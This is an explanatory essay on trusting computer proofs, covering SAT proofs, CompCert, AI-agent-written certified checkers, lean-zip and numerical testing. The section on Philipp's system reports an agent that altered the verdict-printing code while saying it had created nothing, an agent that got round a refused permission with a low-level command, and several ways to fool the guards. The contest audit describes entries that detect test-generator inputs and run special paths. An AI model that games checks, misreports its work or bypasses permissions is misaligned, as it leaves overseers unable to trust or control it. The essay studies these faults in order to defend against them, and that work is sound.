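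Checking this proof was more work than finding it. Adding the hints took 20 years of processor time, and checking the result took almost 16 more. The extra work greatly reduced the amount of software that had to be trusted. Heule had modified his solver extensively for this one problem, and a mistake there could have made it skip solutions. The final check used a small LRAT checker whose developers had proved it correct in ACL2, a theorem prover. Heule also had the checker write out each formula it had read and compared this copy with the original, in case it had misread the file.

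No theorem prover checked the program, about a dozen lines of code, that turned the puzzle into a formula. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) states that believing a theorem proved this way requires accepting that the formula expresses the conjecture, that the code writes that formula, and that the verifier is correct. It adds that a formal guarantee of the first is impossible. This is the problem of statement fidelity again, but it is much milder here than for the Navier–Stokes equations, because anyone who can program can compare a dozen lines of code with a puzzle about sums.

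### Does it matter that nobody understands the proof?

Heule, Kullmann and Marek called proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information". They later found part of an explanation. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7824, the numbers 5180 and 5865 are in one part, and 625 and 7800 are in the other. Both 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² equal 7825², so 7825 fits in neither part. Only the million cases show why those four numbers are always divided this way.

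The proof got a lot of press coverage, and sceptics questioned whether it had any meaning. Heule and Kullmann (2017) replied in *The Science of Brute Force* that such proofs are meaningful and useful given their applications in safety and verification. Heule and Kullmann are right about those applications, because an engineer who wants to know that a signalling system can never show green to two trains on the same track needs the answer to be true but doesn't need an elegant reason for it.

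Mathematicians lose more when nobody can read a proof, because the proof for two parts does not show whether a similar limit exists for three parts or ten. Heule, Kullmann and Marek conjecture that one exists for every number of parts, and suggest that the proofs might grow so fast that the general statement is unprovable in the usual foundations of mathematics. Understanding is also a check, since someone who knows why a theorem holds would probably notice if the formula expressed a different one. If nobody knows why it holds, confidence in the result depends entirely on the encoding and the checker, so both need to be short enough to examine.

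### A system in which AI agents write the checkers

Program verifiers depend on solvers too. Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, turns a program and its specification into queries for z3, a solver that also handles arithmetic, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time. An AI agent rewarded by Verus could therefore exploit a bug in z3. It could also insert a line that makes Verus assume something false, after which Verus accepts anything. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to do this.

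Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, built a system that doesn't require trusting its AI agents or its solvers. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications. The agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the proofs and code, which no human reviews. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. For almost every kind of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Because Verus relies on the solver z3, the system also certifies each answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the Rust checkers.

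The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, of which the human reviewer is responsible for about 5,000 lines of specification. The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 programs, in about the time Verus needed. It accepted all 206 SAT proofs in a test set, some several gigabytes long, and was as fast as the fastest unverified checker. For clingo, which finds solutions to sets of rules and can report that a solution is optimal, both checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 answers. Philipp ran everything on one laptop. The 20 programs were his own examples and the checkers themselves, so he does not claim the same coverage for other people's code.

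### Faults in established tools

Philipp found flaws in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing his checkers with existing tools. For example, the widely used lrat-check accepted the empty clause with no hints as a proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Its companion, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Given the two clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it read 010 as 8 instead of 10 and reported a contradiction.

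Clasp, the solver inside clingo, reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, mishandled withdrawn assumptions. If a user assumed *x* = 1, withdrew the assumption, and then assumed *x* = 2, Sundance ignored the withdrawal and answered "unsatisfiable". It also supplied a proof that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2, which Philipp's own SAT checker accepted because the proof was valid, although it was not about the user's actual problem. His checkers for z3 guard against this by reading the original input themselves and comparing the certificate with it.

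Heule, Kullmann and Marek used drat-trim to check their Pythagorean triples proof. The leading-zero flaw is no reason to doubt their result, because there is no reason for a solver to write numbers with leading zeros, but it does show why Heule's later use of a proven checker was worth the processor time. Philipp reported most of the flaws on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed theirs and z3's had fixed two of three.

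### Leaks in the process around the checkers

Philipp then attacked his own system. He first asked AI agents to deceive it, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before that, one of them had altered the code that prints the checker's verdict and reported that it had created nothing. He switched to a fixed list of deliberate defects:

| Kind of attack | Attempts | Passed before repairs |
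|---|---|---|
| False proof of a satisfiable formula | 5 | 0 |
| Error in the translation from Verus to z3 | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the printed verdict | 3 | 3 |

The checkers stopped all 44 attacks on the mathematics, but 14 of 17 attacks on the surrounding process succeeded. For example, the system blocked agents from changing a frozen specification with their editing tools, but not with an ordinary shell command. The tool that looked for skipped proofs read one line at a time, so it missed an instruction split over two lines. With the verdict code altered, a checker could print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had just rejected.

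After repairs, none of these attacks worked. Philipp warns that this does not show that the guards would stop the next variant. The guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could write to a protected file through a language such as Python and then update the record that is meant to reveal the change. Even a cooperative agent tried to get around a guard by using a low-level command to delete a leftover file branch after being refused permission.

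The agents' own tests were also unreliable. Philipp had other agents review the definition of what Verus's intermediate language means, and four of six reviews found errors, although the agents' validation tool had reported full success every time. One reviewer constructed a false result that the system validated and certified, because two of the system's programs split the same text into symbols differently. Philipp concedes that the reviewers were not fully independent, since nearly all ran the same model and might miss the same errors.

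### What Philipp still trusts

His list of what remains trusted includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust programs, the programs that read input files, the code that prints verdicts, and the tools that guard the specifications. He knows of three bugs that let the version of Verus he used accept false statements. He argues that they don't undermine his results because every certificate also has a checker that does not depend on Verus.

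The specifications are the hardest part to secure. The one for SAT proofs requires only that the checker never accept a proof for a satisfiable formula. A checker could meet it and still secretly reject valid proofs whenever the input contained a certain pattern, or copy its input to an outsider. Philipp built neither checker, but he expects that both would pass every automatic test in his system and that only a person reviewing the specification could notice what it permits.

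He nevertheless suggests using such a system to reward coding agents during training, because they could not cheat through the solver. This is better than rewarding them for whatever z3 accepts, but an agent could still cheat through the guards or the printed verdict, which no certificate covers.

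## Compilers proved correct

Philipp still had to trust several compilers. Almost everyone who proves a program correct does too, because the proof usually covers the source code, while the processor runs a compiler's translation of it.

A compiler turns a line of C such as `total = price * count + tax` into several instructions that fetch three numbers from memory, multiply, add and store the result. An optimizing compiler also reorders instructions, removes those that have no effect, and reuses registers, the few storage slots in which the processor does arithmetic. The output often looks little like the source.

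Compilers also produce far too much output to read. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) mentions an Airbus flight control program that comes to about 4 megabytes of assembly code, the human-readable form of processor instructions. Some makers of critical software review assembly code by hand, after turning off every optimization so that reviewers can match it to the source. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, notes that this slows both development and the resulting programs, and still doesn't fully solve the problem.

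A compiler can silently produce wrong instructions for a correct program, an error called miscompilation. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a four-line example. The program stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another, and returns whether the first is larger. It should return 0, for "false", but a version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux produced code that returned 1, the answer one would get by misreading the bits of 255 as −1.

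Testers can catch such errors because they run the compiled program, but a proof about the source code does not reveal them. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) proposed proving the compiler correct too, since compilers are "complicated programs with a simple specification". The compiled program should behave as the source program prescribes, whether it flies an aircraft or plays chess. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, the French computing institute, built the C compiler CompCert on this idea. They wrote most of it in Coq (now Rocq) and proved it correct there.

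### CompCert's theorem and its conditions

The theorem depends on a definition of behaviour. A program's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, in order, and how it ends: it finishes, runs for ever, or "goes wrong" by doing something that has no defined meaning in C, such as reading past the end of an array. Write *S* ⇓ *B* for "program *S* runs with behaviour *B*". For every source program *S*, compiled program *C* and behaviour *B* that does not go wrong:

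if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*

The first condition, Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*), means that the compiler finished without reporting an error. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a checker that rejects every answer is sound. Ordinary testing is needed to find out whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The second condition is that the source program does not go wrong. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that stores a value in entry 2 of an array whose only entries are 0 and 1. The compiled program might overwrite some unused memory and finish normally, or it might overwrite its return address and continue from a meaningless place. CompCert might also delete the assignment because nothing ever reads the array. The theorem allows all of these outcomes, so a programmer needs separate evidence that the source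 has no such errors.

The formula above is for a version of C in which each program has only one behaviour. Ordinary C leaves some choices to the compiler. If one function prints "f", another prints "g", and the program adds their results, the standard allows either "fg" or "gf". Code compiled by CompCert calls the second function first and prints "gf". The general theorem therefore requires only that the compiled program behave in a way the source allows, or improve on an allowed behaviour that goes wrong.

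A proof that the source program always meets some requirement on its inputs and outputs also covers the compiled program. But a behaviour does not include running time or the contents of ordinary memory. For example, if a program overwrites a password in memory just before it ends, a compiler could remove the overwrite and still satisfy the theorem, because nothing reads that memory again.

### A simulation proof in five steps

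Leroy explains the proof method through register allocation, the stage that assigns variables to registers. A processor has few registers and a program may have thousands of variables, so variables have to share registers. CompCert also drops calculations whose results the program never uses. The small program below reads a number and prints another, and its compiled version uses a single register, *R*.

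| Step | Source program | Compiled program | Variable the program still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = input | *R* = input | *x* |
| 2 | *y* = *x* + 1 | *R* = *R* + 1 | *y* |
| 3 | *z* = *x* × 2 | nothing | *y* |
| 4 | *w* = *y* × *y* | *R* = *R* × *R* | *w* |
| 5 | print *w* | print *R* | none |

With input 3, both programs print 16, even though step 2 changes *R* to 4 while *x* is still 3. The difference doesn't affect the output, because the only later step that uses *x* is step 3, which the compiler has removed. A proof that the programs agree on every input therefore can't require each variable to always have the same value as its register.

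The proof therefore uses a weaker relation between the two programs: they are at the same step, their memory is the same, and every variable that the program still needs has the same value as its register. If this holds before a step, it has to hold after it. Take any step that calculates a variable *v* from *a* and *b*:

- If the program needs *v* later, it needs *a* and *b* now, so their registers hold the right values. The compiled instruction then gets the right result and puts it in *v*'s register. This could only spoil another variable that shares the register, and the compiler never lets two variables share if the program needs both at once.
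- If the program doesn't need *v*, the compiled program does nothing, and every variable that it does need keeps its value.

Other kinds of instruction need similar arguments. The relation holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it holds throughout a run of any length, and the two programs produce the same outputs. The proof handles each kind of instruction once, which is enough to cover every program that can be written with them.

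The condition on sharing matters. If step 5 printed *w* + *z*, the program would still need *x* after step 2. A compiler that put *x* and *y* in the same register anyway would calculate *z* as 8 instead of 6, and its author would get stuck at this point in the proof.

CompCert has a proof like this for every verified stage, and the results combine because each stage starts from the previous stage's output. In 2009 the development came to 42,000 lines of Coq, three quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. By 2016 it had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years. Programs compiled with CompCert ran at least twice as fast as those compiled with GCC without optimization, but about 20 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC at a high optimization setting. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports in *Formally verified compilation* that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen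 qualified the compiler in 2017 for a nuclear energy project.

### Checking each translation instead

Translation validation is a way to trust a compiler's output without proving the compiler correct. After each compilation, a separate program called a validator compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the result only if it can show that the two behave alike. No program can decide this for every pair of programs, so a sound validator sometimes rejects a correct translation.

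The compiler itself needs no proof under this approach. If someone proves the validator correct, and the compiler reports an error whenever the validator rejects its output, the two together satisfy the same theorem as a verified compiler. Philipp used the same arrangement for solvers.

CompCert relies on direct proofs for some compiler passes and on proved checkers for others. It assigns variables to registers with a graph-colouring algorithm whose correctness is hard to prove directly. Leroy's team left that program unverified and proved a small checker correct instead. After each run, the checker confirms that no two conflicting variables share a register. If the check fails, CompCert stops.

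Proving a compiler correct takes a great deal of work once, and every new optimization needs a new proof. A validator can work with a mainstream compiler that thousands of people use, but it may reject the translation an engineer needs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report that Gernot Heiser argues for the validator. Heiser is the lead designer of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. His team's proofs are in Isabelle and CompCert's are in Coq, and the two may make different assumptions about what a C program means, so he prefers to compile seL4 with GCC and validate the result. His reasoning is sound, because a proof about a C program and a proof about its compiler can't be combined if they define C differently.

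### Csmith and the hunt for compiler bugs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums, so the compilers acted as Weyuker's pseudo-oracles for one another. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler had probably miscompiled the program.

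Each random program must have only one correct result, or a disagreement between compilers would not show that one of them is wrong. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results, and much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exists to avoid them. Comparing compilers would also miss a mistake they all shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result.

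"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 bugs in five commercial compilers, five open-source ones and CompCert. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, its main open-source rival. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Each commercial compiler crashed on some program and silently miscompiled another within a few hours of testing. Four of the GCC bugs and nineteen of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimization disabled.

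A compiler can shorten the test "*x* equals *a* or *x* is less than *b*" to "*x* is less than *b*" if *a* is less than *b*. In one of the bugs, LLVM wrongly shortened "*x* equals 0 or *x* is less than −3" to "*x* is less than −3" because it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which made −3 a very large positive number. Faulty checks of this kind, on whether an optimization was safe to apply, were the most common cause of the bugs. A simulation proof of this optimization would have forced its author to show that the check was right.

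Csmith found six cases where CompCert produced wrong code because of errors in the unverified stage that prepares the source. In one, CompCert compiled a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1 so that −1 counted as the larger. Two more bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected them. Csmith also found a few crashes.

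Yang and colleagues found no mistakes in CompCert's optimizations, although they had found them in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after CompCert's developers had extended the verified part, the researchers' testing tool, Csmith, found no case of the newest version generating wrong code in about six years of processor time.

This is better evidence than a long run of successes usually provides, because the same search had found errors in all the other compilers. It covers only the programs that Csmith could write, which had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory. The proof is not limited to those programs, but it does not cover every stage of the compiler, and Yang and colleagues concluded that "verification does not obviate testing".

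### What people who use CompCert still trust

Monniaux and Boulmé went through CompCert, and two variants of it, looking for anything that could still lead to wrong code. Their list includes:

- Coq's kernel, which has had about one critical bug a year. They think it very unlikely that the developers would stumble on one by accident and so accept a wrong optimization.
- The tool that turns the Coq program into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler.
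- The formal definition of C. For a while CompCert misread which of two variables with the same name a line referred to, and reserved three bytes where the standard requires four.
- The unverified early stages, which include most of the work of turning the text of a program into the structure that the proof starts from.
- The description of each processor's instructions, and the code that writes the instructions out as text.
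- The assembler and the linker, which joins separately compiled files into one program. AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that compares the finished program with CompCert's instructions.
- Code from other compilers, such as system libraries. The proof also assumes that a request for more memory never fails.

The bugs the developers found were all in unverified code, mostly in the last few steps of compilation, which expand some instructions and print them. One variant of CompCert printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. Programmers rarely write code that produces this instruction, and the developers found the mistake only by compiling random programs. CompCert itself produced wrong code for copying blocks of memory on four processor families.

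A group in Seoul found a subtler gap when they tried to extend the proof to programs made of several files. In one test, a file set a variable *x* to 1, used a pointer from a second file to change it to 0, and printed *x* + *x*. The program should have printed 0, but when compiled with CompCert 2.4 it printed 2, because the compiler's analysis of read-only memory was wrong when another file supplied the pointer. This did not contradict the theorem, which then covered only programs compiled as a single unit, but most real programs consist of many files. The group also found that one of the proof's axioms was false. A program that defined a function with the same name as one of CompCert's internal helpers could turn 5.0 into 3. Leroy's team corrected both faults, and since version 2.7 the proof has covered files compiled separately by CompCert.

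Monniaux and Boulmé observe that proof-assistant researchers devote much attention to Coq's axioms and its translation to OCaml, but that ordinary systematic testing of the printing code would have found most of the errors the two listed.

### The objection that proofs concern models

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of program proofs decades before CompCert. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, and use the result in their own work. They argued that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust because they are too long and dull to get this attention. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected that a proof can establish facts about a mathematical model of a program, but a real program runs on a physical machine, and only observation can show whether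 the machine matches the model.

Machine checking answers much of the first objection. Coq's kernel checks CompCert's 100,000 lines, so people don't have to, but they do have to read the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. In the 2009 version, the source language's definition was 1,100 lines long. People don't have to check the definitions of the intermediate languages, because the final theorem refers only to the first and last languages. CompCert has also had something like the social process that De Millo and his co-authors thought impossible. The Csmith team, the group in Seoul, and Monniaux and Boulmé have all examined it and published their findings. Lipton's own blog quoted the Csmith team's verdict on CompCert in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

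Compiler proofs are still limited by the length of the definitions they rely on. Yang and colleagues found it hard to imagine a verified compiler for the draft version of C++ at the time, because the draft was so complex. Even a perfect proof would show only that the compiler matched a definition that few people could check.

Fetzer was right about models, as an example from Monniaux and Boulmé shows. One processor has an instruction that reads memory speculatively and returns 0 if the address is invalid. The developers of a CompCert variant included this in their model, but they counted any address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid. The real processor manages memory in larger pages and treats the whole page as valid, so it can return whatever is stored there instead of 0. An optimization that relied on the 0 could have passed every proof and still produced wrong programs.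 The developers corrected the model, and Monniaux and Boulmé report no harm from the error.

All engineering calculations depend on models, though. A bridge designer who calculates loads assumes that the steel has its rated strength, and somebody tests the steel. A compiler proof similarly reduces what people need to test. Instead of testing the optimizations on as many programs as possible, they can concentrate on whether a fairly short description of the processor is accurate. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend checking CompCert's descriptions against real platforms and point to a formal description of ARM processors that its developers tested with ARM's own validation suite. Csmith was also a test of the kind Fetzer demanded, because it ran compiled programs on real machines and would have exposed a serious mismatch in the features it covered.

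### A compression library written and proved by AI

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. This specification is precise but incomplete, because two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The library therefore also needs its other theorems about the compression format.

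The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The researcher removed all the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not give up early because it knew the code was verified. The agent, a Claude model, ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for failures. They ran the library nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours.

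They found two bugs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. It used the content size listed in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file that listed a size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which returns to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more into them, which can overwrite other data. In April 2026 the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

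The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's compression code. The proofs may be only partly responsible, because Lean also protects unproved programs against many such errors, and the agent emphasised the language in its own assessment of the code. The round-trip theorem could not have excluded either bug, because it covers only data that the library itself has compressed, and both bugs require a maliciously crafted file.

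### From application code to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports an attempt to make the chain of proof much longer. Jason Hickey, who worked on proof systems as a professor at Caltech, directed a small group of Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. By his account, in five weeks they produced application code, a verified compiler for a small language, a simple program for running several tasks, and a processor design. He reported all the figures himself, and he says the results may not carry over to other people.

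The compiler is about 5,000 lines of Lean. It is much less ambitious than CompCert, because it compiles a simple source language chosen for the project rather than the whole of C. But the effort such work takes has evidently fallen a long way since CompCert's first three person-years. No human reviewed any proof, and Hickey spent his time on the statements and the designs.

To make the statements easier to judge, the agents also restated each specification in simpler terms and proved in Lean that the original implies the restatement. The simple version may be weaker than the original but not stronger, so if it is good enough for the purpose, the original is too. This helps with the problem of statement fidelity, although someone still has to read the simple version correctly.

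Lean checks only the step from the specifications to the parts of the circuit that Lean programs generated. Engineers describe a circuit in a language called Verilog, which other software converts into a layout of components. No general tool can import Verilog into Lean, so the later steps rely on solvers that compare each version of the circuit with the previous one. This comparison, which is translation validation applied to hardware, can reveal a mistake in the conversion but not one in the original description.

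The design that Hickey submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, the components that store a circuit's current state. Of these, 288 (31.9 per cent) came from circuits generated in Lean, and agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614. He revised the design before manufacture, which raised the total to 1,468, and has not published the share from Lean for the new version.

Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's record. A log of other errors that the agents caught is numbered up to 256 and includes overstated measurements and faulty formal statements. The count of zero incorrect proofs depends on Lean's kernel being sound, and Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs that summer. Nothing suggests that Hickey's agents exploited one.

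Fetzer's objection applies fully to this project because no physical chip exists yet. The manufacturer expects to deliver the first chips in May 2027, and until then nobody can compare the processor with the model.

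## Numerical software and the audit of AI-written routines

Leroy's team proved CompCert correct by finding a relation that holds when a program starts and that every step preserves. Turing (1949), in *Checking a large routine*, had proposed a similar method for ordinary programs in a talk at the opening conference for EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. He compared it with checking this addition:

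1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768 = 26104

Because of the carries, one person has to check the whole sum. But if whoever did the sum also writes down the column totals (34, 17, 29 and 23, from the right), four people can check a column each, and a fifth can confirm that 34 + 170 + 2900 + 23,000 = 26,104.

Turing wanted programmers to write down what should be true at certain points in a program, so that a checker could confirm each claim separately. His example computes factorials (4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24) using only addition. To get from 3! = 6 to 4!, it adds up four sixes. Once it has *r*!, it adds copies of *r*! until there are *r* + 1 of them, and the programmer claims that after *s* copies the running total is *s* × *r*!. The checker confirms that one more copy gives (*s* + 1) × *r*!, and that *r* + 1 copies make (*r* + 1)!. The checker must also confirm that the program stops, so the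 programmer names a quantity that keeps decreasing until it does, such as an upper limit on the remaining running time.

Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) lists Turing's 1949 talk first among three texts that started the field of program proof. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* proves the talk's factorial routine correct with Why3, a modern verification tool. Turing's argument was about whole numbers, but the machine could hold only some of them, so his claim holds only for results below 2⁴⁰, a condition he mentioned and then ignored. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion and 15! is about 1.3 trillion, the claim fails from 15! onwards.

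### Why scientific programs have no answer key

Most scientific programs approximate throughout their calculations. A computer working in single precision keeps 24 binary digits of each number, about seven decimal digits. It stores 0.1 as roughly 0.1000000015, and it rounds again after almost every operation. Programs also replace continuous quantities with finite sets of values. A program that simulates air flow, for example, calculates the wind only at a finite number of points.

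The output of numerical software is approximate even if the program has no bugs, and usually nobody knows the exact answer. Comparing two programs is also harder than it was for compilers, because two correct programs will often disagree in the last few digits, and somebody has to decide how much disagreement to accept. A specification for numerical software is usually a limit on the error, and engineers have several ways to test against that limit without knowing the right answer.

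### Putting the answer back into the problem

One way to check a computed answer is to calculate its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the original problem. According to Fountoulakis and colleagues, Turing did this in 1948 for matrix inverses. The same idea works for a single number. Suppose a program returns 0.33 for 1/3. The residual is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01, and a standard formula then limits the error to 0.33 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.0033. Here the limit equals the exact error, although the calculation never used the true value of 1/3.

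A small residual doesn't always mean a small error. For example, the equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1, but the wrong answer *x* = 2, *y* = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. The two equations describe nearly the same line, so points far apart on it almost satisfy both. The condition number measures this sensitivity and is about 40,000 here. The relative error is at most the condition number times the relative residual, which in this example is 40,000 × 0.00005 = 2. The actual relative error is 1. A program that certifies such an answer must therefore bound the condition number as well as the residual, and allow for rounding in its own calculations.

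An error bound is a theorem about a method and covers every input that meets its assumptions, whereas a residual checks only one answer. In *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, a paper about the standard routines for matrix arithmetic, Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026) use the classic bound for adding up *n* products, which limits the error in double precision to about *n* × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of the products' absolute values. They also construct a case that nearly reaches this bound. The first product is 1 and all the others are 2⁻⁵³. Since 1 + 2⁻⁵³ rounds back to 1, a program that adds the products one at a time returns 1 however many there are, and after a million terms the error is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the program instead adds the products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, the factor of a million in the bound falls to 20.

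### Refinement, backwards problems and intervals

Programs that divide space or time into steps allow another test, which is to make the steps smaller and watch how the answer changes. For example, the area under the curve 1/*x* between 1 and 2 can be estimated by cutting it into strips with straight tops:

| Strips | Estimated area | Change from previous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75000 | |
| 2 | 0.70833 | 0.04167 |
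| 4 | 0.69702 | 0.01131 |
| 8 | 0.69412 | 0.00290 |

In theory, halving the width of the strips should divide the error by about four, and the successive changes in the estimate shrink by factors of 3.7 and 3.9. If that pattern continues, the remaining error after eight strips is about a third of the last change, or 0.00097. The true area is 0.69315, so the actual error is also 0.00097. A mistake in the method, such as using only the left edge of each strip, would show up because the error would only halve each time. But a program that used the wrong curve would also converge smoothly to the wrong area.

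To catch that kind of mistake, testers build a problem backwards from its answer. Suppose a program solves the equation d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + *f*, where *f* is an outside influence. The tester picks an answer, say *u* = *t*², and substitutes it into the equation to get *f* = 2*t* + *t*². The program then receives this *f* and a starting value of 0, and its answer at *t* = 1 should approach 1 as the steps get smaller. If the programmer has written +*u* instead of −*u*, the answers will approach 1.87. This method also works for equations that nobody can solve, because the tester never has to solve them. The problem need not make physical sense, but it has to exercise every term in the equation, or errors in the terms it leaves out will go unnoticed.

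Interval arithmetic tracks uncertainty during a calculation. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and tripling it gives the interval from 0.999 to 1.002. The result is guaranteed to contain the true value, provided the arithmetic itself is correct. But the intervals often become much too wide. If *x* lies between 0.333 and 0.334, the computer calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −0.001 and 0.001, because it treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated. In a long calculation, the final interval may be correct but too wide to be useful.

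### Two tolerances for a QR routine

Many scientific programs rely on QR factorisation, a routine that takes a square table of numbers, the matrix *A*, and finds two matrices, *Q* and *R*, whose product is *A*. *R* has only zeros below its diagonal. *Q* is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but never stretches them. Both are easy to undo, so people use them to solve equations and fit curves to data. If *A* has the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2), then *Q* has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and *R* has the rows (5, 2.2) and (0, 0.4).

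A public contest in the summer of 2026 asked for fast QR routines for graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI systems. GPU MODE, a community of programmers who work with these chips, organised it. Its checker required every returned number to be finite, and it also tested two residuals:

- Factorisation: ‖*R* − *Q*ᵀ*A*‖ ≤ 20*nε*‖*A*‖
- Orthogonality: ‖*Q*ᵀ*Q* − *I*‖ ≤ 100*nε*

Here *n* is the number of rows, *ε* = 2⁻²³ is the spacing of single-precision numbers just above 1, *Q*ᵀ is *Q* with its rows and columns exchanged, and *I* is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The size ‖*M*‖ of a matrix *M* is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its columns. For *n* = 1024, *nε* is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, so the first residual may be up to 0.24 per cent of the size of *A*, and the second may be up to 0.0122.

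The checker needs both conditions. A program that returned only zeros for *Q* and *R* would meet the first perfectly but fail the second, because the residual would be 1.

Both tolerances grow with *n*, as is usual, because more operations mean more rounding, and they become quite loose for large matrices. Fountoulakis and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor routine that rounded its input to bfloat16, which keeps only 8 of the 24 binary digits, before factorising it. The checker rejected all 300 of the routine's results for matrices of order 32 and 176, but only 49 of 450 for orders 1024 to 4096.

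### The audit

The winning routine took 1.22 milliseconds on the contest's graded inputs, 107 times faster than the baseline's 131 milliseconds. The baseline used a routine by NVIDIA. The organisers had invited entries from "you and your agents", and some contestants built theirs with AI coding agents. One of them, who wrote *Auto-research with codex* under the name sankalp, came twelfth out of 183 after submitting more than 1,500 versions in two weeks. He and the contestant who ranked fifth said that QR was new to them.

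In November 2026, Fountoulakis and colleagues published an audit of the five fastest entries. They used the contest's generator to create new inputs covering ten families of matrices, seven sizes and several levels of difficulty, then applied the contest's checker on the same model of chip. All five entries had passed every test in the contest, but each failed at least once in the audit, while the baseline passed every time.

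| Rank in the contest | Failures in 1,050 tests | Families with failures | Chance of passing 12 random tests at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 9 of 10 | 15% |
| 2 | 46 | 2 of 10 | 58% |
| 3 | 327 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 10 | 97% |
| 5 | 357 | 10 of 10 | 0.7% |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The last column follows from the failure counts, assuming the tests are independent. The contest timed and checked entries on twelve scored cases after an initial round of 22. If the scored cases had been a random sample of the audit's inputs, the third and fifth entries would almost certainly have failed at least one. But contestants could resubmit repeatedly and keep whatever passed.

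The winner returned non-finite values whenever it received a matrix of order 32, 176 or 352 in which some columns were linear combinations of others. Other entries had subtler errors. Four of the five entries also contained code that checks whether an input looks like one of the generator's constructions and then runs a special method for it. When the order is 1024, one of these entries checks four matrices from the batch and, if they match a particular construction, factorises only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

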